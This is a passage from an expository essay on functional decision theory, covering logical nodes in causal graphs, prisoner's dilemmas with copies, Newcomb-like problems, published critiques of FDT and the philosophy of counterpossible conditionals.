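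Dice could be made to behave like calculators. Suppose two identical machines throw identical dice onto identical tables, and an observer knows the speed, the angle and everything else that affects the result. The laws of mechanics determine how the dice will land, but the calculation is too long for her to do. She should still give a six a probability of 1/6 on each die, but now a double six also has a probability of 1/6, because both dice will land the same way.

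Altair remarks that if the universe is deterministic, we could regard all probabilities as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, and leaves open where to draw the line. But for all probabilities to be of this kind, we would also need to know the exact starting conditions, and nobody knows those for an ordinary throw of the dice.

### Learning without looking

The observer can improve her probabilities while both screens are still blank. She might begin by casting out nines, which works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The digits of 678 add up to 21, and those of 21 to 3. The digits of 987 add up to 24, and those of 24 to 6. Since 3 × 6 = 18 is a multiple of 9, the product must be one too. But 669,186 and 669,168 have the same digits in a different order, so the digits of both add up to 36. Both candidates therefore pass the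 check, and each keeps its probability of 1/2.

She then looks at the last digits. Since 8 × 7 = 56, the product must end in 6, which rules out 669,168. Her probability that L is 669,186 rises to 1, so her probability that each screen shows 669,186 also rises.

She has observed nothing new about either calculator. In the purely physical graph, she would have to revise P(O_M | C_M) and P(O_N | C_N) separately, and nothing in the graph would explain why both change at once and by the same amount. With the logical node, she revises one probability, and the changes to both conditional probabilities follow from it.

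### Two calculators show 17 and one shows 18

Merging the two screens into one node would give the right table for two perfect calculators. A commenter on Gary Drescher's February 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* pointed out that methods for causal graphs already merge nodes that provably have the same value, and objected that the problem has more to do with duplicates than with logic. But as Altair notes, one calculator might have a faulty carry mechanism, and then the screens could differ. We would need to keep a separate node for each screen and add a logical node for the correct answer.

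In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gives an example with faulty calculators. Three of them work on the same problem, and two show 17 while the third shows 18. We would naturally conclude that the answer is probably 17. To put a number on "probably", suppose that 17 and 18 are equally likely beforehand, and that each calculator independently has a 10 per cent chance of error, in which case it always shows the other number. The probability of getting these three results is then

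- 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 17
- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if the answer is 18

The probability of 17 is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. One of the 17s cancels the 18, and the remaining 17 provides as much evidence as a single calculator would.

A fourth calculator of the same kind will show 17 if the answer is 17 and the calculator works, or if the answer is 18 and it fails, so the probability that it shows 17 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If we had only physical nodes and already knew the error rate, we would learn nothing about the fourth screen from the first three, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

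Yudkowsky finds it intuitive to treat the answer as a cause and the calculators as its unreliable effects, but he suspects this is not quite the right graph. A broken calculator may be correctly performing a different calculation, such as addition without carrying. He suggests that a more principled graph would represent our uncertainty about which calculation each device performs.

The difference matters when faults are shared. Suppose the two calculators that show 17 have the same type of chip, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a design flaw makes every chip of that type give the wrong number. The third calculator has a different chip with its own 10 per cent chance of error. If the answer is 17, the shared design is sound and the third calculator has failed, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the answer is 18, the shared design is flawed and the third calculator works, which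 has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of 17 is now only 0.5, because the two matching screens count as one piece of evidence. We have to examine the machines to find out whether their errors are independent, because a logical node does not contain that information.

### What the node leaves open

The product's node represents something the observer does not know, and the arrow from it to a calculator's screen shows how her expectations about the screen depend on the product. Yudkowsky disclaims any belief that Platonic objects such as numbers physically cause what the screen shows. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects.

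They insist that a match between two calculators is not enough to justify a logical node. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, someone who knows that their colours match can infer one colour from the other, just as she can with what the screens show. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The node applies when both machines carry out the same computation, even if they share no history.

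The node also needs a prior probability, which the graph does not supply, and the choice of prior can change the conclusion. Suppose that before looking at the three faulty calculators with independent errors, we had worked through the problem ourselves and given 17 a probability of only 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1 against. The three screens favour 17 by 9 to 1, so its probability would rise to 9/28, or about 0.32, and 18 would still be the better guess. Altair leaves the prior to some other reasoning process. The logical inductors and heuristic estimators of the previous section attempt to describe such a process.

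It is also unclear how to connect several logical nodes. Altair proposes grouping the physical results in a graph by the calculation that produced them and giving each group its own logical node, but adds that nobody has an algorithm for placing the nodes or choosing the conditional probabilities. Suppose a third calculator, on Mars, is about to compute 339 × 1,974. Its inputs are different, so it belongs to a different group. But 339 is half of 678 and 1,974 is twice 987, so its screen must also show 669,186. An observer who has not noticed this might treat the two logical nodes as independent and expect mismatches that cannot happen, repeating the original mistake with computations.

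Once she notices the halving and doubling, she should connect the nodes, but it is not obvious which way the arrow should point. An arrow between an earthquake and a burglar alarm points to the alarm, because the earthquake can set it off and not the reverse. Here, each product can be inferred from the other, and neither seems to come first. Either arrow can produce the same probabilities, so the direction doesn't matter for predicting what the screens will show. It matters when we suppose that one output is different and ask what else would change.

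Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and they are unsure whether it can be done within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which gives an agent's decision rule its own node, similarly concludes that agents following FDT need to know the effects of intervening on logical variables, and that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

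## Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Two sound calculators working on the same product cannot disagree, and an observer who treats their screens as independent will make bad bets. An agent may face a similar problem when somebody else is running her own program. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic programs that play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each knows that the other is identical, they cannot communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. The agent's payoffs are:

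| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The opponent has the same payoffs with the roles reversed. The agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever her opponent does. She also gets 2 more if her opponent cooperates, regardless of her own choice.

The name comes from a story about two arrested bank robbers, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by betraying the other. Real robbers might feel loyalty or fear reprisals, so Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* replaces them with two charities, each convinced that its own mission matters more. Each charity knows something damaging about the other, and each is meeting privately with the same donor.

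A follower of CDT treats her opponent's act as settled, because nothing she does can affect it. If p is the probability that he cooperates, her expected payoffs are:

- for cooperating, 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- for defecting, 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so she doesn't need to know p. A friend who had already seen the opponent's move would tell her to defect, whichever move it was. This dominance argument is the best one for defecting. But her opponent reasons the same way, so both defect and each receives 1.

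A follower of EDT chooses the act that would be better news. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would be certain that her copy had too, and would expect a payoff of 2. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect 1. She therefore cooperates. One point in favour of this reasoning is that it uses everything she believes about her opponent. A follower of CDT is just as certain that both players will act alike, yet she compares her options by imagining that they might not.

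A follower of FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. The same function determines what both programs do, so she asks what that function should return. If it returns Cooperate, both programs cooperate and she receives 2, and if it returns Defect, both defect and she receives 1. As Arbital notes, Douglas Hofstadter had already suggested that "superrational" players would consider how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own.

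### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, her writing depends causally on the screen, and it also depends subjunctively on the sum. The screens in Mongolia and on Neptune depend subjunctively on one product, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by putting subjunctive dependence where CDT has causal dependence:

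FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

The terms have the following meanings:

- A is the set of available acts, and a stands for each of them in turn.
- P is the agent's probabilities.
- G is a graph showing what depends on what. It contains logical nodes as well as physical ones.
- x is what the agent has observed. In the game with a copy there is nothing to observe, so we can ignore it.
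- FDT(P, G, x), inside the brackets, is the name of a node in G. The node stands for the output of the agent's own decision function when its inputs are P, G and x.
- do( … = a ) is an intervention that sets this node to a.
- V is the utility of the result, and E[…] is its average, weighted by probability.
- argmax picks the act for which this average is highest.

The same expression appears on both sides without making the reasoning circular, because the agent needs only a variable for her output and does not have to know its value in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

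In the game with a copy, the graph has a node F for the function, with arrows from F to the agent's act and her opponent's act, and from both acts to her payoff. The CDT formula intervenes only on the agent's act, which cuts the arrow from F to that act and leaves the probability of the opponent's act unchanged. The FDT formula intervenes on F, so both acts change together, and the agent compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection.

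The formula takes G as given, so it leaves open how to draw the logical arrows, a difficulty described in the previous section. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that decision theorists tend to use even ordinary causal diagrams as heuristic devices instead of formal mathematical objects. That criticism applies more strongly to G. Another question, discussed in the next section, is whether it makes sense to suppose that F returns something it does not.

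### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem with the same structure, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

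The follower of CDT again holds fixed what she cannot affect. Whether or not the box is full, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she takes both. In the FDT graph, the agent's function has an arrow to her act and another to the prediction, because the predictor has a good model of that function. Supposing that the function returns "one box" makes the opaque box 99 per cent likely to be full, and supposing that it returns "both" makes it 99 per cent likely to be empty:

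- for one box, 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- for both boxes, 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of FDT therefore takes one box, as does a follower of EDT, who gets the same two figures by conditioning on her act. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between two similar players is a Newcomb problem. The opponent's cooperation corresponds to the million dollars, and the gain from defecting corresponds to the thousand.

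FDT and EDT differ on the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent chance of the same cancer. An agent who does not know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. For simplicity, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Her expected payoff is then $990,000 conditional on refraining and $11,000 conditional on smoking, as in Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT refrains.

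A follower of FDT smokes, as she would under CDT. The lesion does not contain a model of her decision function, so supposing that the function returned a different output does not change her chance of having the lesion. If that chance is one half, her chance of avoiding cancer is also one half, and the expected value is $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for refraining.

Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that no one could consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky replied by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered a binding commitment in each case. Before the prediction, she would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would see no point in committing not to smoke, since this would not protect her from cancer. So even by causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

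The lesion problem is still a weak case against EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be evidence of the lesion. The problem also requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires, since she could otherwise infer from a craving for cigarettes that she had the lesion. Eells used this point to defend EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the problem is "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it.

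They put more weight on a problem from Soares and Fallenstein called XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying is good news because it implies that there are no termites, so a follower of EDT pays, no matter how much she knows about her own mind.

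But paying does not get rid of the termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, someone disposed to pay loses an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the predictor, while someone disposed to refuse loses only the $10,000. Followers of either CDT or FDT refuse. This is a stronger case than the lesion because the agent knows her own desires, and her act still appears to be evidence about whether she has termites, which does not depend on what she does.

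### When the opponent matches only most of the time

An opponent need not be a perfect copy for these questions to arise. Soares and Fallenstein consider one who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In their graph, the opponent's act depends on the agent's function and on a random variable. Intervening on the function gives:

- for cooperating, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
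- for defecting, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

A follower of FDT therefore still cooperates. If the acts match with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m. The two are equal when m is 0.75, so she should defect if m is lower.

This threshold comes from comparing what she gains and loses by cooperating. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 whatever her opponent does. With an 80 per cent match, it also raises his probability of cooperating from 0.2 to 0.8. His cooperation is worth 2 to her, so she gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. She should cooperate whenever her choice raises his probability of cooperating by more than one half.

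In Newcomb's problem the threshold is far lower. Leaving the transparent box costs $1,000 and a full opaque box is worth $1,000,000, so leaving it is worthwhile if that choice raises the probability of a full box by just over one in a thousand. The choice breaks even when the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein give a less exotic example, in which an artificial agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90 per cent accuracy. If the programmers cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, the agent's expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

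A follower of CDT defects in all these games, because her act does not cause her opponent's. A follower of EDT cooperates when the probability that their acts match is above 75 per cent, whatever explains the match, but for a follower of FDT the explanation matters. Suppose that the 80 per cent comes from a survey of pairs of players who grew up in the same town, where some learned to cooperate at school and others learned to defect. If her opponent's schooling settled his act, and he neither models her decision nor reasons as she does, then supposing a different output for her function leaves his act unchanged. She therefore defects, because her payoffs are again 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting.

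### What counts as the same computation?

A follower of FDT therefore has to decide which other things compute her function. The simplest test is to compare source code. Arbital describes a tournament in which each program can read its opponent's code before moving, and credits Moshe Tennenholtz with the observation that a program can safely cooperate when that code is an exact copy of its own. But this test fails if somebody has renamed a variable in the copy. (Programs that search for proofs about each other can do better, as a later section explains.)

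Soares and Fallenstein ask whether the agent would still recognise her own algorithm if the opponent's version were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately disguised. No method can recognise every copy, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. An agent who does not recognise a disguised copy will treat its act as independent of hers and defect. The copy will do the same, and each will receive 1 when it could have had 2. An agent who suspects a disguise can assign a probability r to her opponent being a copy. If his act is independent of hers when he is not a copy, cooperating raises the chance that he cooperates by r, so she should cooperate if r is more than one half.

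Now suppose her opponent is a sheet of paper. Somebody wrote "Defect" on it years ago, without knowing anything about her, and a referee will read it out as the opponent's move. If she defects, the moves match. But if she had cooperated, the paper would still have read "Defect", and she would have received 0. As with the two pink calculators, the match doesn't mean that one would change with the other. Arbital's example is a stone with the word "cooperate" on it, against which she should defect and collect 3.

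However, the paper's history matters. If its author had worked through the agent's program by hand and written down the result, he would be like the scribe in Paris. If the program had returned Cooperate, the paper would have read "Cooperate". Two sheets could therefore be physically identical, and a follower of FDT would need to know their histories to tell that one depends on her function and the other matches its output by coincidence.

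*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* argues that such questions are more about what the agent knows than about the physical world. In its example, two players receive 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise, and player 1 will in fact choose A. We can tell player 2 either that she will inevitably make the same choice as player 1 or that player 1 will choose A. The physical situation is the same apart from what she hears, but she treats player 1's choice as varying with hers in the first case and as fixed in the second. She chooses A either way, so the example does not show which treatment is right when they lead to different acts, as they do in a prisoner's dilemma. There, an agent who hears that her opponent will match her should cooperate, and one who hears only that he will cooperate should defect. An agent who hears both is in much the same position as one who can see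 into the predictor's boxes before choosing.

A predictor's rough model is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function, so that the agent has a kind of twin in the predictor's mind. Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most ways of predicting people don't work like this. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. This could be enough to create a Newcomb problem, since the predictor has to be only slightly better than chance. On the most natural reading of FDT, the correlation is merely statistical, and the agent should take both boxes. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that defenders of FDT could accept this result, but he thinks the theory would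 then lose much of its appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

MacAskill also doubts that there is a sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity. We can imagine a series of cases in which something like the lesion gradually becomes more complex until it is a full-blown predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. The calculation with r suggests a partial reply. An agent who is unsure whether some process models her function can assign a probability to its doing so, and any theory based on expected utility will switch its advice when a probability crosses a threshold. This reply works only if there is a fact about whether the process models her function.

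MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator computes something different from ours, but if it marks positive numbers there, the two calculators perform the same computation in different notations. In his view there are only two physical processes, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them.

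The minus sign alone is not a serious problem for FDT. Whatever we call the two algorithms, anyone who sees 4 on one screen can infer −4 on the other, and both would have been different if the sum had been different. If an opponent runs the agent's program with its two outputs swapped, she can likewise work out that he will cooperate exactly when she defects, and collect 3. She needs to know how his act varies with hers, not whether to call him a copy. The more serious problem is that there may be far too many copies. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as running an algorithm, a great many processes run a great many algorithms. In MacAskill's example, some part of the US economy might happen to mirror the agent's decision function, and she would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output. A defender of FDT needs a principled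 way to exclude such mappings.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) attempts to define which computations a world runs. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. In Kosoy's physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Roughly, a world runs a program if the world's physical state could not have been the same had the program returned something else. The screen of a working calculator passes this test, and a sheet of paper that reads "Defect" by coincidence should fail it. The agent can then look for its own program among those that the world runs, so nobody has to label the copies. One limitation is that the framework excludes agents who would prefer a world because fewer computations run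 in it. Another is that the test starts from a hypothesis that already links programs' outputs to physical states, so some of the difficulty of drawing G reappears in the choice of hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which studies infra-Bayesian learning without the physicalism, uses Newcomb's problem as an illustration and argues that followers of CDT and EDT both fail to capture the causal structure of their environment.

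### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly from its results. Two followers of FDT who play each other receive 2 each, while two followers of CDT receive 1 each. In Newcomb's problem, FDT followers usually leave with $1,000,000 and CDT followers with $1,000. They suggest that a parent would be glad to hear that a daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

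The standard defence of CDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, so it is no surprise that they end up rich. One could just as easily reward people for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how she decides it. They call a problem *fair* if the result depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, and report that they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. But they concede that they cannot define fairness precisely. If somebody punishes everyone who acts in the same way as a certain follower of FDT, for example, the result depends only on acts, yet a copy of that follower will always lose and others may win.

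They also argue that CDT can give advice its followers should find absurd, with a story in which Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where to find her, and his predictions are perfect. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. A follower of FDT stays, because she will die in either city and staying saves $1,000. A follower of CDT who expects to stay believes that Death will be in Damascus and, holding that fixed, that she would be safer in Aleppo. Once she expects to flee, Damascus looks safer. Joyce has proposed a procedure that ends this loop by leaving her 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay, which makes staying and fleeing look equally good.

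Suppose we offer her, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. She knows that the coin would give her an even chance of survival and that without it she will certainly die. But her causal calculation treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so it gives her about an even chance without the coin, and she declines to pay. Levinstein and Soares brought this line of argument into *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020 with *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which adds new counterexamples to the older theories, including one in which the best act is causally dominated.

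Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is unpersuaded. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections because they were well known outside academia. He notes that most defenders of CDT do not accept that it goes wrong in cases like Death's. He also argues that whether FDT does better depends on what we measure. If we measure who gets more in a given decision problem, however it arose, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. If we ask what sort of agent an engineer should build to get the most over its lifetime, we also count the problems that an agent avoids by having the right disposition. MacAskill similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether they are evaluating acts, agents or decision procedures.

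Schwarz then gives a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT does badly by either measure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a childless life is worth 10 to him, a life with children 1 and never existing 0, and that his father's choice had a 95 per cent chance of matching what FDT recommends. If FDT recommended having children, he would exist with probability 0.95, for an expected value of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If it recommended not having them, he would exist with probability 0.05, for an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A man who follows FDT therefore has children and gets 1, while a man with the same father who follows CDT takes his existence for granted, remains childless and gets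 10.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the case is inconsistent if the match between father and son is perfect. The father would have reasoned about his own father, and so on back through the generations, and the chain could never have started. If the match is imperfect, the commenter argued, following FDT makes the man more likely to exist, so FDT still does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant the imperfect version and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in it.

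The disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Schwarz compares two sons whose fathers both follow FDT. The son who follows CDT benefits from a sacrifice he would not make himself, like a defector who collects 3 because his opponent cooperates regardless. If we instead compare a family that follows FDT with one that follows CDT, the CDT family dies out as soon as one of its members faces the choice. The usual argument for cooperating with a copy compares whole pairs in the same way, since two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defender of FDT who dismisses Procreation because the son can't control his father's choice would have trouble explaining why the twin's choice should count. Someone who accepts Schwarz's comparison has in effect already accepted the causal way of comparing acts.

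Schwarz suggests that an engineer could also get cooperation by building agents who follow CDT but care about each other. Here, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises her opponent's by 2. If she values his payoff as much as her own, cooperating is better by 1 whatever he does, so she cooperates if she follows CDT. She would do so whenever she gave his payoff more than half the weight of her own. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

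This may be good advice for an engineer, but it does not settle what two selfish agents should do. If an agent cares about her opponent, the payoffs in the table should already include that, and Arbital's example of rival charities is meant to show that a dilemma can remain even then. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he denies that this makes FDT's advice rational.

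The debate has continued, but positions have changed little. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has the three theories compete directly in an evolutionary simulation and argues that FDT also performs well in more classical games. Schwarz's point about measurement applies here, since the designer has to decide how often agents meet others who reason as they do. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* contends that if the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, the agent must take one box. But most critics deny either that the two depend on the same procedure or that this matters. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* makes both objections, arguing that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations and that the recommendations its defenders attribute to it are implausible.

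Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. A moderately accurate predictor could rely on ordinary statistical patterns, and Neal argues that it is clearly rational to take both boxes in that case. He argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated agent would be conscious too, and someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the simulation. Suppose she thinks the chances are even and wants the real participant to be rich. Taking one box has a one-half chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a one-half chance of costing $1,000, so a follower of CDT should take one box. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this kind of argument by stipulating that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent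 knows she is not in it.

Neal's argument gives no support for cooperating with a copy. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, but in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent knows that her act has no effect on her copy's, even if she cannot tell which of the two she is. Neal therefore recommends defecting, as long as the players have only the selfish motives that the problem usually assumes.

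## Supposing that a product had been different

A follower of FDT who plays against her copy considers two outputs for her function, although it has only one. This kind of supposition is easier to examine when nothing is at stake. The product of 678 and 987 is 669,186. Suppose it were 669,168:

1. 678 × 987 = 669,168, by supposition.
2. 678 × 987 = 669,186, by multiplication.
3. So 669,186 = 669,168, and subtracting 669,168 from both sides gives 18 = 0.

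Once we have 18 = 0, every other statement follows too, a result logicians call explosion. For example, suppose a bookmaker will pay a customer $18 if it rains in Paris tomorrow and $0 if it doesn't. Since 18 = 0, he will pay $18 whatever the weather. But he pays $18 only if it rains, so it will rain. If another customer has bet on dry weather on the same terms, the same argument shows that it will stay dry.

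To stop the argument, we have to give something up, such as the rule that 18 is different from 0. On an 18-hour clock, the hand returns to 0 after 18 hours, and arithmetic on this clock is consistent. Both 669,168 and 669,186 are multiples of 18, so on this clock they both equal 0. The product is then 669,168, but it is also still 669,186, and we wanted to suppose that it was one number instead of the other.

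We could give up a step of the multiplication instead. We can find the product by subtracting 678 × 13 = 8,814 from 678,000. To get 669,168, we need 678 × 13 to be 8,832, so 678 × 3 must be 2,052 instead of 2,034. Since 678 + 678 = 1,356, we then need 1,356 + 678 to be 2,052. Eventually some simple sum must come out wrong, and the mistake affects other calculations, so three tickets at $6.78 each now cost $20.52. We could equally have put the mistake in the final subtraction and left the price of the tickets alone, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one place to the other.

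A third possibility is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Such logics usually drop the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which the first section used to derive a million-dollar payment. The supposition then no longer implies unrelated claims about the weather in Paris, but it still gives the product two values. An agent who supposed a different output in this way would be supposing that her function returned both Cooperate and Defect.

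The remaining option is to keep the supposition and most of arithmetic without drawing all of their consequences. Philosophers disagree about whether conditionals understood this way can be true or false in any interesting sense.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

The standard theory of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if they topple over in the worlds that are most like ours apart from the missing tails. There is no possible world in which 678 × 987 is 669,168. On Lewis's account, any conditional that starts from this supposition is true, because no world could be a counterexample. Stalnaker reaches the same result by adding an absurd world in which every sentence is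 true.

Philosophers call such conditionals vacuously true, and vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are vacuously true. If vacuism is right and FDT uses ordinary counterfactuals, the theory can't rank any acts, because every claim about the payoff from the other output would be true, as with the two-line program.

Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) defends the opposite view with an example about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, but it still seems plainly false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly done it. Nolan adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and judges conditionals with impossible antecedents by the nearest impossible worlds. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago develop this approach at length in *Impossible Worlds*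 (2019). An impossible world need not contain every consequence of what is true in it, so the product can be 669,168 there without 18 being 0.

This avoids explosion, but we still need to know which impossible worlds are nearest. Consider three candidates:

- In the first, only the product itself is different, and every step of the multiplication is as usual. A calculator that works through the steps will therefore show 669,186.
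- In the second, 1,356 + 678 is 2,052. A calculator that relies on this sum will show 669,168, but one that reaches the product by another route will still show 669,186.
- In the third, every sound method of multiplying 678 by 987 gives 669,168, so both calculators show it.

The first world seems to differ least from ours, but the logical node from the earlier section requires the third, because changing the product at that node changes both screens. A defender of FDT can reply that "nearest" should mean nearest in the respects that matter to what depends on the product. That is reasonable, but it uses the graph's arrows to choose the world, when the choice of world was supposed to tell us where to draw the arrows.

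Perhaps mathematical facts have a natural order, and we could draw an arrow from each fact to those it explains. When we suppose that one fact is different, we would change only what lies downstream. If 2 divided 17, then 17 would not be prime, because being prime means having no such divisors, but it would be odd to add that 2 + 2 would no longer be 4. This works well for 17, but not for the equal products 678 × 987 and 339 × 1,974, because neither seems to explain the other.

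Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that the supposed counterexamples to vacuism fail when we think them through. Someone who answered 11 to 5 + 7 might be said to have been wrong even if 5 + 7 had been 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind lead to 0 = 1. Someone with no right answers would then have one right answer. In later work, Williamson suggests that we reject some counterpossibles out of a habit that is reliable only when the supposition is possible. Once we accept that something would not have happened under a supposition, we reject the claim that it would have.

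Matthias Jenny's *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018) takes its examples from a branch of mathematics, where it is harder to put them down to habit. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and the validity problem asks whether a given formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. No algorithm solves either. Jenny considers two conditionals:

- If the validity problem were solvable by an algorithm, the halting problem would be too.
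- If the validity problem were solvable by an algorithm, there would also be an algorithm for deciding which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Experts accept the first conditional and reject the second. A program that could look up answers to the validity problem could use them to solve the halting problem, but no program could use them to decide all of arithmetic. If both conditionals were vacuously true, it would be hard to explain why experts treat them differently.

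A vacuist can reply that theorists draw the distinction with different sentences. Their theorems are about programs with access to an "oracle", a black box that supplies answers to some problem. These theorems can be stated without supposing that an impossible algorithm exists. On this reply, the first conditional is a loose way of stating a theorem, while the second is true but misleading because it suggests a theorem that doesn't exist.

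Even if the vacuist is right about the English sentences, the oracle is useful to a decision theorist. We can replace the multiplication routine with a black box that returns 669,168 and work out what every device that queries the box will display. No law of arithmetic has to fail, because a box can return any number. This is much like intervening on a logical node, and it leaves the same problem of deciding which devices query the box, since real calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune compute the product themselves.

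### Three objections to FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that an agent can suppose a different output for her function. The first is explosion. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible to refute it. If there were a largest prime, for example, then multiplying all the primes together and adding 1 would give a number that none of them divides, so that number would be a prime larger than the largest one. In such proofs, mathematicians accept whatever follows, including the contradiction. An agent in Newcomb's problem who reasoned this way about an output her function doesn't produce would conclude that the opaque box was empty, that it held $1,000,000 and that it held a round square.

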